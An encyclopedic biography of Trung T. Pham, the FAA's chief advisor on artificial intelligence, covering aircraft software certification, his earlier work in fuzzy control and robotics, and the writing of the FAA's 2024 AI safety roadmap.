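# Trung T. Pham, the FAA's Chief Scientific and Technical Advisor for Artificial Intelligence

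## The post of FAA chief advisor on artificial intelligence

Trung T. Pham, an electrical engineer, has been the Chief Scientific and Technical Advisor (CSTA) for artificial intelligence and machine learning at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since June 2022. The FAA regulates U.S. civil aviation and approves aircraft designs. It judges aircraft software largely by the record of how engineers specified, wrote and tested it. Machine-learning software is fitted to data, so it does not have this record in the usual form. Pham is the agency's senior expert on this problem.

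The FAA's official biography, *Trung Pham, Ph.D*, last updated in February 2026, gives Pham's title as Chief Scientific and Technical Advisor for Artificial Intelligence. Pham (2024) dated the hiring to June 2022 in slides titled *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*. An FAA organization chart edited on 4 October 2026 still lists Pham in the post.

### How an applicant proves a design safe

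Certification is the FAA's formal finding that an aircraft or its equipment meets the safety rules. For a new design, the process ends in a type certificate for a product, which the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* defines as an aircraft, an engine or a propeller. *How it Works*, an FAA guide for the public, divides the work into seven phases that the agency shares with the manufacturer, beginning with a briefing on the proposed aircraft.

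Section 21.20 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the company seeking approval, known as the applicant, to show compliance with all applicable requirements and to give the FAA the means by which it showed this. Under the current text of eCFR's *§ 21.17 Designation of applicable regulations*, those requirements are generally the ones in force on the date of application, plus any special conditions, which are extra rules that the FAA writes for a design it did not foresee in its existing rules. The central steps in the FAA's *Order 8110.4C* (2022) are generating compliance data and substantiating it, followed by the FAA's own compliance finding.

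The rules for aircraft systems are mostly general. A system must perform its intended function and not introduce an unacceptable hazard. Such rules do not specify how to demonstrate this, so the FAA also recognizes means of compliance, which are accepted methods for an applicant to show that a design meets a rule.

The usual method for software is development assurance, which uses evidence from a disciplined development process to show that the software meets its requirements. The standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in December 2011. The FAA recognized it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance in a 2017 advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*. An applicant who chooses this means must follow the circular in every applicable respect. The FAA still lists the circular as active.

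DO-178C sets objectives for planning, development, verification and other processes. It also describes activities that satisfy each objective and the evidence an applicant should have at the end. The amount of work required depends on the software's level, which a safety assessment of the whole system sets according to the harm a failure could do. The levels are A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) and E (no effect on safety).

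Much of the evidence consists of traces. For example, an aircraft may have to sound a warning when it descends below a certain height with its landing gear up. Engineers break that requirement into smaller ones for the software, then write code and tests for each. A reviewer can then trace the requirement to its code and passing test, or trace a line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. This helps the reviewer find code that no requirement justifies and requirements that no test covers.

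### Where machine learning breaks the chain

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. An engineer chooses the form of the model, often a neural network, and collects examples. A training procedure then adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs match the examples well enough. A network trained to find runways in camera images detects the edge of a runway through the combined effect of its weights, without any line of code written for that purpose.

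The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the agency's 2024 plan for AI in aircraft, describes a problem with tracing the requirements of learned models. In ordinary systems engineering, a designer derives each lower-level requirement from the one above and can explain the step. With a learned model, the lowest-level requirements are the model itself, perhaps thousands of weights performing basic arithmetic, and the designer cannot trace them back to anything the aircraft needs. The usual methods still work once training has fixed the model, because engineers can program it into a chip and trace the program to the model's definition.

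Learned models also make failure analysis harder. Engineers normally list the ways a component can fail and work out the consequences of each. The FAA warned in the roadmap that engineers may be unable to identify a learned model's anomalous behavior at all. It proposed extensive stress testing, backed by further tests on the system and the aircraft, as one possible solution.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, a 2026 paper comparing aviation certification with AI governance, argues that two-way tracing presupposes determinism (the same input always gives the same output) and that a trained network is not deterministic. That claim is too broad. A network whose weights no longer change can give the same output for the same input every time, and the FAA's roadmap treats "learned AI", which stays fixed after training, as deterministic. The roadmap has a separate category for "learning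 AI", which keeps changing in operation. The paper argues more convincingly that the real source code is the training process and the weights, and that the requirements document specifies neither.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, cites work showing that machine-learned systems are compatible with conventional development assurance up to level C for select applications, including a classifier of runway signs. That leaves levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The paper also cites a literature review that found that mathematical proof, monitoring during operation and limits built into the system's architecture each meet only some of the objectives, and that no single method is sufficient at every level.

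In 2018, Congress told the FAA to draw up a research plan for certifying new technologies. The agency conceded in its *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* that existing practices did not consider assurance requirements for the data-driven side of machine learning. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report in the US government's transportation library, describes similar uncertainty about certification and recommends new standards specific to AI.

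In the roadmap, the FAA expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned AI, but says that learning AI may need new ones. Applicants with neural networks lack a settled means of compliance, so for now they work out the evidence with the agency project by project, in documents called issue papers. This process is slow and requires FAA staff who understand the technology. The agency wrote in the roadmap that it could not rely on its conventional aviation experience here, and listed hiring an AI advisor as part of its response.

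### What a CSTA does

The FAA created the role of Chief Scientific and Technical Advisor (CSTA) two decades before the AI post. *Regulation and Certification (AVR) Chief Scientific and Technical Advisor and Senior Technical Specialist Programs* (2002) established the role on 31 December 2002. A revision, FAA Order 8000.80A, followed in August 2010 and was in force when Pham arrived.

Under Order 8000.80A, a Chief Scientific and Technical Advisor (CSTA) was the FAA's expert in one specialty. CSTAs led research and determined which results the agency could most feasibly use. They advised executives, engineers and safety inspectors, represented the FAA in national and international work, helped with accident investigations, published papers and ran training. They had wide discretion over which issues to pursue, within their resources and the priorities of the FAA's aviation safety organization,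 and they ranked their own work when other offices asked for help.

Candidates needed a graduate degree, equivalent specialized experience, or both. The FAA also typically looked for a nationally or internationally recognized expert with significant research, widely read publications, and extensive aviation-related experience.

The same order covered a related role, the Senior Technical Specialist (STS). An STS also had to be a recognized expert, but mainly through operational and technical experience, and did not need a CSTA's level of education, recognition or publication history. Specialists worked with CSTAs to coordinate the testing, evaluation and introduction of national programs and procedures, and they helped draft regulations and policy. Both roles were advisory and reported to the same level of director, so they differed much less in authority than in scientific standing and type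 of work.

In Order 8000.80A, the FAA called CSTA recommendations "major determinants of technical solutions for the FAA" and required the responsible office to follow up and document a final position accepting or rejecting the recommendation. Under the order, CSTAs also identified the need for policy and influenced it, while the accountable directorates and divisions wrote and issued it, sometimes asking a CSTA to take the lead.

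### The 2023 order and the limits of the post

Order 8000.80A covered only about the first ten months of Pham's tenure. According to the FAA's record, Order 8100.5E cancelled it on 9 April 2023. The replacement, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service* (2023), describes in general terms how that service is organized. It does not list duties for individual CSTAs, and it contains nothing that replaces the accept-or-reject requirement.

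It does list the functions of the Senior Technical Experts Staff Office (AIR-20), where the FAA placed the CSTAs together with research and development. The office gives strategic advice, interprets policy and guidance for projects, collaborates where policy does not yet exist, supports the resolution of technical conflicts and helps develop standards. As described, its role goes beyond advice and support only in research and development, where it directs the requirements.

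The same order assigns decision-making powers to other divisions. AIR-500 and AIR-700 issue design approvals. AIR-600 develops regulations and policy, and its functions include establishing means of compliance outside approved guidance. This function is important for AI because neural networks are the kind of product that approved guidance does not fully cover. Pham can recommend what evidence should count, but a different division formally accepts new methods.

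A CSTA's role is advisory under both orders. The 2010 order stated this limit explicitly and applied it to the CSTA personally. Since 2023 the limit has followed from how the FAA divides functions among its offices, and the agency's published orders no longer require anyone to answer a CSTA's recommendation in writing.

An undated FAA job notice describes the duties of another CSTA post, in aircraft computer software. The holder gives expert advice to type certification boards, accident investigation teams and reviews of special conditions, plans research, trains FAA and industry staff, and coordinates with foreign regulators. After an accident, the advisor helps determine causes and recommends remedies. Pham's duties may differ in detail.

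### The experts' office

The CSTAs and specialists make up the Senior Technical Experts Program (STEP), which AIR-20 manages, according to the FAA's *Senior Technical Experts Office (AIR-20)*. The FAA's *AVS Senior Technical Experts Program* describes STEP as a resource for the whole agency that contributes to standards, certification, policy and the safety of aircraft already in service.

The October 2026 FAA chart shows 14 Chief Scientific and Technical Advisors (CSTAs) and seven specialists under an acting director. Most of their fields are long-established branches of aeronautics, such as composites, crash dynamics, propulsion and wake turbulence. The FAA's *Senior Technical Experts Program (STEP)*, a directory from July 2025, lists both a CSTA and a specialist for composites, flight deck human factors and flight simulation. Pham is the only person listed for artificial intelligence in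 either document. Neither lists anyone for aircraft computer software, the specialty in the job notice and the closest to Pham's own.

The organization above AIR-20 has changed. In January 2026 the FAA (2026) announced the largest restructuring in its history. Under it, a new Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Organization continues the certification work of the former Aviation Safety Organization. AIR-20 is still an office on the October chart, and Pham is in it.

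### The written remit of the AI post

The FAA describes the AI post on its web page *Technical Discipline*, last updated on 25 July 2024. The Chief Scientific and Technical Advisor works to "retain and broaden" American leadership in research and knowledge about how aviation systems may use machine learning and about how to evaluate the integration of machine-learned components with aircraft software. The second area bears most directly on certification, since a learned model is installed in an aircraft as one component among many conventional ones.

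The wording has barely changed over the years. The FAA's *Trung T. Pham, Ph.D* (2022), the first official biography, lists the same two tasks, as does the February 2026 biography. None of these versions lists approving designs or issuing policy as part of the job.

The discipline page also lists techniques that the work may include: algorithm development, data analysis and the analysis of neural networks, with both supervised and unsupervised learning. Supervised learning uses training examples labeled with the right answers, while unsupervised learning finds structure in unlabeled data. The FAA singles out regression, which estimates a numerical quantity from data, and convolution, which slides a small filter across an image to detect features and is the basis of many image-recognition networks. The list does not include large language models. Regression and convolution both suit the uses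 that the FAA reported in the roadmap as industry's initial focus: complex algorithms and image processing.

The strongest statement on the page is that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance." It is not entirely clear which systems the FAA meant. The preceding sentence concerns applications that continuously improve the performance of an engineering system during its operating life, which is close to the roadmap's definition of learning AI. If the FAA meant only those applications, the statement is hard to dispute, because an assessment made before a system enters service cannot cover a version that does not exist yet.

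A narrower version of the claim fits the evidence, namely that traditional design assurance still covers most of an aircraft system that contains a learned model but cannot by itself cover the model. If the claim is meant to apply to all machine learning, it is hard to reconcile with the roadmap, which the FAA's head of aviation safety signed two days before the page was last updated. In the roadmap, the FAA planned to apply conventional system safety, human factors and software standards to AI "to the greatest extent possible", with supplementary guidance for validating the learned model. The demonstrations at level C are also evidence against the broader claim.

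## Education and work before the FAA, to 2022

Pham trained as an electrical engineer in Houston and worked in oil exploration, space robotics and university teaching before joining the FAA. The FAA's 2022 biography gives the fullest account of these years but no dates for any job or degree. *January Plenaries*, a speaker page from RTCA, the standards body that publishes DO-178C, repeats the FAA's text on his earlier jobs almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation.

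The only dates come from *Trung Pham*, a profile on The Org, a website that compiles organization charts. It places his engineering degrees between 1979 and 1990, his time at the University of Talca from 2008 to 2020, and his time at the Air Force Academy from 2020 to June 2022. The June 2022 date agrees with Pham's own slides about when he joined the FAA. The Org gives no source for the other dates, so they are best taken as approximate.

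### Rice University and oil exploration

Pham earned a bachelor's degree, a master's degree and a doctorate from the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering at Rice University. The FAA lists Rice Endowment, Texas Valedictorian and Welsh Foundation scholarships for the bachelor's degree. Pham held a fellowship from the US Office of Naval Research for the master's degree and one from NASA for the doctorate. The FAA does not give the subject of the doctorate. Pham also has an MBA from the University of Houston–Clear Lake, with a scholarship from the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas.

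According to the FAA, Pham worked "earlier in his career" as a process engineer at Seiscom Delta United and AMF GeoSpace, and processed seismic signals for oil exploration. It is unclear whether he did this work before, between or after his degrees. In a seismic survey, a crew sends vibrations into the ground and records the echoes from layers of rock. The echoes are weak and the recordings are noisy, so engineers filter the recordings, line them up and add them together until the layers stand out.

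### Robotics for the space station

The FAA describes Pham as a technical specialist and staff engineer at NASA's Johnson Space Center, working on automation and robotics in the Space Station Program. It does not mention McDonnell Douglas, a contractor on the station, which the title page of Pham's 1990 slides, *Active Damping in a Flexible Manipulator*, lists as Pham's employer. The two accounts are compatible, since contractors' staff often work on a NASA center's programs, but Pham was not a NASA employee, at least at the time of the talk.

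Pham gave the talk at a workshop that McDonnell Douglas and NASA's Ames Research Center held in Huntington Beach, California, on 14 and 15 November 1990. *Workshop on Fuzzy Control Systems and Space Station Applications* (Aisawa and Faltisco, 1990) records that McDonnell Douglas engineers brought problems from the space station to a panel of specialists in fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning with statements that are true to a degree. One engineer asked about guiding a spacecraft to a rendezvous, and another asked how long to treat an astronaut for decompression sickness.

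Pham's problem was the Space Shuttle's robot arm. The arm was long and flexible, and its tip vibrated when it moved. Pham listed several causes: the links bent, the brakes and gears at the joints had some give, and the joint controllers had an effect of their own. The basic equation in the slides describes one vibrating mass:

Ma + Cv + Kr = f

Here M is the mass, C the damping, K the stiffness and f the external force. The displacement, velocity and acceleration are r, v and a. To model a long rod, an engineer treats it as a chain of small segments and applies the equation to each one.

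Pham then said that a good controller should minimize vibration, response time, error and energy. One efficient solution, according to the slides, is "bang-bang" control. The controller computes a quantity from the arm's state and its vibration, then applies the maximum torque to the joint if the quantity is below a limit and the minimum otherwise. Pham suggested correcting the estimate of the vibration with camera observations, weighted by how much the engineer trusts them.

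The talk ended with a question to the panel about whether fuzzy logic could simplify the computation. Michio Sugeno, a professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology and the author of a well-known book on fuzzy control, advised against feedforward, in which a controller acts on a prediction without waiting for a measurement. Sugeno added that feedback works less well with a time delay. Pham expressed interest in comparing the two.

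The slides contain no answer to the question. Pham simulated a simplified arm with one link and one joint, under a conventional controller. But the idea was a natural one to raise in Houston at the time. *Fuzzy logic applications to expert systems and control*, a paper on work at Johnson Space Center, describes fuzzy controllers for spacecraft guidance and camera tracking, and lists robot arms among the further uses the center was considering.

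### How fuzzy control works

In *Robust Fuzzy Controllers Using FPGAs*, NASA engineer Monroe contrasts fuzzy control with the classical method, which needs a detailed mathematical analysis of the machine. A fuzzy controller starts from rules in ordinary words, such as "if the vibration is small, use high torque."

In an example with invented numbers, a bang-bang controller applies 100 units of torque to a robot arm when the arm's tip vibrates by less than 5 millimeters, and 20 units otherwise. If the vibration rises from 4.9 to 5.1 millimeters, the torque drops from 100 to 20.

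A fuzzy controller for the same arm has two rules. If the vibration is small, the torque should be 100, and if it is large, the torque should be 20. The designer decides that a vibration of 0 millimeters is entirely small, one of 10 millimeters is entirely large, and anything between is partly each. A vibration of 4 millimeters is then small to degree 0.6 and large to degree 0.4. The controller weights each rule by its degree:

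(0.6 × 100) + (0.4 × 20) = 68

At 4.9 millimeters the torque is 60.8, and at 5.1 millimeters it is 59.2. The sudden drop has gone.

Real controllers usually have rules with several conditions. Negnevitsky (2002), in teaching slides on fuzzy expert systems, explains that the controller combines a rule's conditions into a single truth value, then applies that value to the rule's output. When "and" joins two conditions, the combined value is usually the smaller of the two. If the vibration is small to degree 0.6 and the payload is light to degree 0.3, a rule that requires both has a truth value of 0.3.

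The torque of 68 in the first example comes from two written rules and one sensor reading, so it is easy to trace, unlike the output of a trained neural network.

### The two textbooks

The FAA credits Pham with two technical books but does not name them. They are very probably *Introduction to fuzzy sets, fuzzy logic, and fuzzy control systems* (2001) and *Introduction to Fuzzy Systems* (2006), both by Guanrong Chen and "Trung Tat Pham."

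The match is an inference, but several facts support it. Boustany, reviewing the 2001 book *Introduction to Fuzzy Sets, Fuzzy Logic, and Fuzzy Control Systems*, lists Chen at the University of Houston and Pham at the University of Houston, Clear Lake, where the FAA's Pham took an MBA. The FAA also says Pham taught control theory, AI and neural networks at the "University of Houston," which may mean Clear Lake. *Some applications of fuzzy logic in rule-based expert systems* (Pham and Chen, 2002) gives Pham's name as "Trung T. Pham," as the FAA does. That paper and the 2006 book share two unusual examples, a system for diagnosing health problems and an autofocus camera. The 2006 book also has a section on fuzzy controllers for a robotic manipulator, the subject of the 1990 talk.

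Both books have seven chapters on the same topics in the same order, and they differ in length by one page. The 2006 book looks more like a revision of the first than a separate work.

Boustany, an engineer at General Motors, recommended the 2001 book as a textbook and called its approach rigorous. The criticisms were mostly about teaching. The interval mathematics was tedious to work through, and the book presented several ways of turning fuzzy results into one definite output without explaining why an engineer would choose one over another. Boustany also recalled that many control engineers had distrusted the field. Advocates said fuzzy control needed no mathematical model of the machine, yet many used such models to check their results. Some celebrated successes also relied on sensors or motors that the older systems had lacked, so the improvement may not have come from the fuzzy logic.

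The 2002 paper, *Some applications of fuzzy logic in rule-based expert systems*, applied fuzzy logic to expert systems, which are programs that reach decisions from rules supplied by specialists. Fuzzy rules let a designer combine several experts' opinions in one system, even when those opinions are vague. Besides the diagnostic system and the camera, the paper covered a system for financial decisions. It supported all three with numerical simulations, which showed that the calculations work but didn't measure how well the systems would perform in a clinic or a bank.

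The sixth chapter of the 2001 book covers adaptive fuzzy control. It is the chapter most relevant to Pham's later work at the FAA, where Pham compared learning AI with adaptive control. An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs. In the example above, it might lower the 100 units of torque after the arm picks up a heavy load and starts to shake.

The corresponding chapter of the 2006 book by Chen and Pham covers several methods. With gain scheduling, engineers prepare settings in advance and the controller switches between them as conditions change. A self-tuning regulator recalculates its settings from an estimate of how the machine is behaving. A model-reference system adjusts its settings until the machine responds as a chosen model would. Engineers can test every setting in a gain schedule in advance, but a self-tuning regulator, like AI that learns, can arrive at settings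 that nobody has tested.

### The University of Talca

In Chile, Pham was a visiting professor at the University of Talca and directed its Center of Research in Information Technology. The Org says he was there for twelve years, though the FAA calls it a "stint." He taught computer science and directed two nationally funded research projects.

The first project was on proving that products are genuine, using what the FAA calls "embedded double-encryption in RFID." Radio-frequency identification (RFID) uses small tags that send a code to a nearby reader by radio. A manufacturer can tag each product and keep a database of valid codes, so that a shop or customer can check an item by scanning it. Encryption makes it harder for a counterfeiter to read or invent a valid code, but by itself it does not stop them from copying a tag's encrypted contents onto another tag. The FAA does not describe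 Pham's scheme, but double encryption normally means encrypting the data twice, so that breaking one layer is not enough to read it.

The FAA describes the second project as data mining on authentication activity in the Internet of Things, the network of everyday objects that exchange data. Each authentication scan can record a tag, a place and a time. If the same tag is scanned in two distant cities within an hour, one of the products is probably fake. Such analysis could catch copied tags that encryption misses, but it is not clear whether Pham's project used it this way.

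Pham also received funding from the US State Department's Fulbright program to coordinate a fleet of cheap drones for detecting forest fires. The method was swarm intelligence, in which many simple machines produce useful group behavior without a central controller by following local rules and exchanging information. For example, a drone might move away from areas its neighbors have already searched, and signal them to come when it detects heat. The fleet can cover more ground than a single aircraft and keep working after losing a drone. Other engineers have pursued similar ideas. Gustavo Vejarano of Loyola Marymount University, whom Wakelee-Lynch interviewed, has a $200,000 grant to study networks of small drones that monitor wildfires and share what they find.

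AC3E, an engineering research center at a Chilean university, reported that fires between the regions of Maule, which includes Talca, and La Araucanía burned 426,000 hectares and hundreds of homes in one summer.

According to the FAA's biographies, Pham led all three projects, but a brief search in English and Spanish found no paper or university page with results from any of them. It is unclear whether the tags resisted counterfeiting or the drones detected any fires.

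### The Air Force Academy

Pham's last job before the FAA was as a professor in the Department of Computer and Cyber Sciences at the US Air Force Academy in Colorado. Pham also researched and developed applications of AI and machine learning for CyberWorx, which the FAA describes as the Air Force's center of innovation in cyber security. The FAA names no particular system or result from this work. The department and CyberWorx now share a building, according to *A comprehensive approach to developing a cyber mindset*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

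Neither of Pham's FAA biographies lists any work on certifying civil aircraft. His closest experience to aviation was on the space station program and at the Academy. His long background in control and AI was the stronger qualification.

### Changes in the official biography

The FAA's 2026 biography is shorter than the 2022 version and differs in several details. It omits all the scholarships, including the McDonnell Douglas one, and doesn't mention that company elsewhere. It keeps only the Navy and NASA fellowships, which a misplaced phrase links to the MBA. The 2022 version makes clear that they were for the master's degree and the doctorate.

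The FAA has also changed some of its descriptions. In 2022 it wrote that Pham "taught" at the University of Houston, and in 2026 that Pham was a professor there. It now describes the Fulbright grant as "U.S. State Department-funded," which is accurate but less specific. It describes the two Chilean authentication projects together as research using RFID and Internet of Things technologies, and no longer mentions double encryption or data mining.

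Both versions list the same totals for Pham, more than 35 years of software and AI experience and more than 50 publications, so the 2026 figures probably date from 2022 or earlier. Both also list a Best Paper Award at the 2018 ENEFA conference in Valparaíso, Chile, without naming the paper. The award's date is consistent with The Org's dates for Talca.

Pham's professional memberships are also the same in both versions. Pham is a senior member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and of the International Society of Automation, and a distinguished speaker for the International Measurement Confederation. The FAA also lists Pham as an active member of a technical committee on measurement in robotics.

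## Appointment and the writing of the AI roadmap, 2022 to 2024

The proposal for an FAA roadmap on AI came from outside the agency, a few months before Pham joined. The Research, Engineering and Development Advisory Committee (REDAC) advises the FAA Administrator on research, and its subcommittee on aircraft safety met on 1 and 2 March 2022. The subcommittee's chair, McVenes, wrote in *Subcommittee Report* (2022) that companies were already researching AI and needed guidance on using it where safety was at stake. The FAA's research plan through 2027 funded only two AI projects, neither before fiscal year 2024, and left two others unfunded. Companies had no published schedule for the guidance.

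The subcommittee asked for a phased roadmap showing the order in which the FAA would publish guidance on certifying systems at different levels of criticality, certifying models according to the data used to train and test them, and updating models after certification. Guidance on updates matters because a company whose runway detector does badly in snow will want to retrain it on winter images, and needs to know how much of the approval process it must repeat. REDAC (2022) sent the request to the FAA's acting administrator, Billy Nolen, on 15 April with the full committee's support.

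The FAA agreed that industry needed guidance, but in its reply it cited a different project, a long-range plan with NASA for verifying autonomous systems. This did not satisfy the subcommittee. In a second *Subcommittee Report* that October, McVenes (2022) explained that AI and autonomy are separate. Conventional software can fly an aircraft autonomously, and AI can do as little as advise the crew.

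McVenes also explained the request more bluntly than in the spring, saying that companies were reluctant to put AI into new products because they did not know how certification would work. Other regulators had published roadmaps, but the subcommittee found them "vague, ambiguous, and not useful" to industry. It repeated its request and asked the FAA to speed up the lower-risk uses. This time the FAA promised a detailed roadmap, mentioned that it had recently hired a chief advisor on AI, and said it would report back in spring 2023.

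### Recruitment

Pham gave the only account of the hiring in *I'm Here to Learn*, an interview with Adams for the aviation-training publisher Halldale. Friends at the FAA told Pham about the opening. He was teaching at the Air Force Academy in Colorado, and after he applied, FAA staff flew there to recruit him.

In slides from September 2024, Pham listed the June 2022 hiring as the first step after REDAC's recommendation. The hiring did come after the recommendation, but the FAA had probably already decided to fill the post. REDAC's letter came only about two months before Pham started, the subcommittee had not asked for an advisor, and the FAA's first reply did not mention one.

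Pham told Adams that the job began with a six-month "honeymoon period". It ended around February 2023, when REDAC called to ask what had happened to its roadmap. The FAA had promised the committee an update for that spring, and according to Pham's timeline, planning had started in January.

### The work plan of February 2023

Pham answered REDAC with a work plan. Pham's *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA* defined a roadmap as a work schedule for reaching a specific goal within a given time. Accompanying technical guidance would explain how to do the tasks, and research would supply the procedures for that guidance.

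The plan's short-term goal was a feasible roadmap for certifying AI components in aviation systems. Pham wanted it to reuse existing methods as far as possible, agree with foreign regulators' approaches, and draw on the "safety continuum". This is the FAA's term for the range of risk that society accepts, from scheduled passenger flights, where it accepts the least, to experimental aircraft and drones. The long-term goal was a roadmap for using AI in the FAA's own work, such as data analysis, and for training its staff. Pham limited the 2023 work to the short-term goal, partly so that it would produce a finished result.

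Pham proposed starting with particular machine-learning applications and generalizing later. The argument for this order is that applications differ in the evidence they need. If a network approximates a known equation, engineers can compare its answers with the exact ones. A network that recognizes runways has no such equation, so their evidence has to come from images. However, the early cases give little help to a company whose product resembles none of them.

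The FAA kept this approach in the roadmap, where it chose three kinds of AI application to study first: replacing equations that are too slow to solve in flight, recognizing features of an image, and perceiving the aircraft's surroundings.

### The three overarching properties

Pham planned to judge each application by three "overarching properties" that the FAA had been developing with NASA and industry. These describe what the finished system must be like, whereas DO-178C sets objectives for the development process. The applicant has to argue, with evidence, that the system has the properties.

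Pham named the properties intended functionality, correctness and safety acceptability. An invented example is a camera system that finds the runway during an approach:

- **Intended functionality** concerns whether the engineers have defined the right behavior. If the airline flies to Alaska and the definition leaves out snow-covered runways, the system fails here, however well the software works.
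- **Correctness** concerns whether the system does what the definition requires. If the definition allows an error of two meters at the runway's edge and the system is five meters off at dusk, it is incorrect.
- **Safety acceptability** concerns whatever else the system does. A network trained on runways may also respond to a straight, well-lit road. Nobody asked for that behavior, and the applicant has to show that it cannot cause unacceptable harm.

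Two months later, Pham renamed the third property from "safety acceptability" to "innocuity", and the FAA kept the new name. It is better because the old one could describe all of certification. The FAA later called innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Tracing code to requirements cannot expose unwanted behavior in a network, because the network produces an output for every possible image, including kinds its designers never considered.

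Under the plan, universities would look for efficient ways to compute whether a model had the first two properties. For the third, the FAA would work with other government bodies on runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks the system's output during flight and can hand control to a backup. In the roadmap, the FAA asked why a backup that can guarantee safe performance shouldn't be used all the time. One possible answer is that the backup is safe but less useful because, for instance, it might abandon every landing.

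### The April version

On 12 April 2023, Pham presented a longer version, *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA*. The additions were mostly arguments that neural networks are less foreign to engineers than they appear. In one, he compared an artificial neuron with a PID controller, a standard device that multiplies an error, its accumulated total and its rate of change each by its own setting and adds the results. A single neuron also multiplies its inputs by numbers and adds them, but the comparison does not hold for a whole network.

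Pham also wanted to replace machine learning jargon with ordinary engineering terms. The slides define "uncertainty in learning" as error, the output in the training data minus the network's output. This definition leaves out how far to trust a model's answer on a new input, which is what researchers often mean by "uncertainty". A network with almost no error on its training data can still be unreliable on new inputs.

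The most useful addition concerned DO-178C. Pham showed a slide with a few lines of code that run a network. For each neuron, the code multiplies the inputs by their weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function. Verification under the standard can show that such code represents the network's algorithm, but not that the network fits its training data or that the weights meet the functional requirements. The code on the slide happens to contain a mistake that illustrates this limit, since it uses a neuron's number where it needs a layer's. A conventional code review should catch that mistake but would not reveal a bad set of weights.

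### Coming second

Both versions of the plan ended with a defense of the FAA's late start relative to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which had published its first AI roadmap in February 2020. Pham cited latecomers that overtook earlier products, including Internet Explorer after Netscape, the iPhone after the BlackBerry, and Google after Yahoo and AltaVista, and concluded that being second "allows a learning opportunity from the first".

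The list is weak evidence because it includes only latecomers that won. A regulator is also in a different position from a company. If Apple is late with a phone, customers can buy one from another company, but an applicant for an American certificate has to wait for the FAA.

What the FAA did with the time supports the claim better. Pham told Adams that EASA was "very instrumental" in explaining the problem at the beginning. According to the September 2024 slides, EASA's work and industry's experience with it informed the FAA's roadmap. The subcommittee's complaint about vague roadmaps also gave Pham a specific fault to avoid.

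AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) reports that EASA released a revised roadmap, its second, in May 2023 and a paper with new guidelines for companies in 2024. Both came out before the FAA's first roadmap.

### From plan to release

Pham gave REDAC this sequence in September 2024:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Planning begins |
| May 2023 | Writing begins |
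| September 2023 | First internal review |
| October 2023 | First discussion with industry |
| January 2024 | Second internal review |
| March 2024 | Second discussion with industry |
| April 2024 | Final internal review |
| June 2024 | Final draft |
| August 2024 | First official release |

The original schedule ran from January to October 2023 and ended with the roadmap's release. Pham showed the same schedule in April 2023, a month before the writing began. The roadmap therefore came out about ten months late, and its first discussion with industry took place in October 2023.

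Pham told Adams that the document changed after every conversation with industry, which probably explains part of the delay. The FAA wrote that it had widened the project's scope during the work to include using AI to improve safety, as well as making AI safe. The roadmap also had to take into account President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October 2023.

David Boulter, the FAA's head of aviation safety, signed the roadmap on 23 July 2024. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported that the FAA "quietly released" it at a meeting of experts the next day. It was public by 15 August, when *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* appeared in Military & Aerospace Electronics. In the interview, Pham recalled that management signed it in August, a few weeks later than the actual date.

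### Pham's part and the agency's

Pham wrote and presented the work plan. After the plan was approved, a team inside the FAA drafted the roadmap and talked with industry, according to Pham. The FAA invited members of RTCA and SAE, another standards body, along with several trade and professional associations, and some companies approached Pham directly. Pham also contacted regulators in Canada, Britain and elsewhere. Management approved the roadmap, and Boulter signed the foreword.

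The roadmap lists no authors and mentions the FAA's chief advisor only as a recent hire, so crediting Pham with particular passages would be guesswork. But comparing the roadmap with the work plan gives some idea of Pham's influence. The FAA set out seven guiding principles: work within the existing aviation system, focus on safety, avoid personifying AI, distinguish learned AI from learning AI, proceed incrementally, begin with lower-risk uses, and use industry's consensus standards.

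Several of these were in Pham's plan, including the reuse of existing methods, the step-by-step approach and beginning with lower-risk uses, though the subcommittee had already asked for the last in October 2022. The plan did not include the distinction between learned and learning AI or the warning against personification. Pham did come close to that warning in the April slides, which ended with a joke about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* whose moral was that computers are "number-crunching machines".

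### Criticism of the pace and the detail

The subcommittee had asked for the order in which guidance would appear, and the roadmap gives only part of it. The FAA committed to issuing guidance for low-risk systems first and estimated that internationally agreed methods for high-risk learned AI might be possible in three to five years. It wrote that every new version of a model must go through safety assurance again, with effort in proportion to the risk, but gave no procedure. It offered the least guidance on training data, which it left mainly to research.

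The schedule is also incomplete. The FAA planned drafts of two policy documents for the end of 2024. In one, it would tell applicants to disclose any use of AI early, and in the other it would list points to discuss with the agency. Papers recording settled policy for specific uses would follow in early 2026. The date was "TBD" for the industry standard on learned AI and for advisory circulars, which set out what the FAA will accept from applicants in general. Pham had defined a roadmap as a schedule with a timeframe, and the undated items do not meet that definition.

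The FAA answered that it could not yet know what evidence would be enough. It said that AI methods and their uses vary so much that a single guideline might not be feasible, and that the timing of guidance would depend on experience from real projects and on the standards bodies. This is a reasonable defense of the missing dates for high-risk systems, but it is less convincing for low-risk ones, where the FAA expected to start and companies most needed to know what to submit.

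Other criticism concerned the agency more broadly. FedScoop's *The FAA is probing how to use AI for national airspace safety* said the FAA had "slowly explored" AI and mentioned earlier reporting on the hurdles it faced. The FAA did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. The article covers the agency's own use of AI, the goal that Pham had put off in 2023, so it offers little evidence about the pace of certification.

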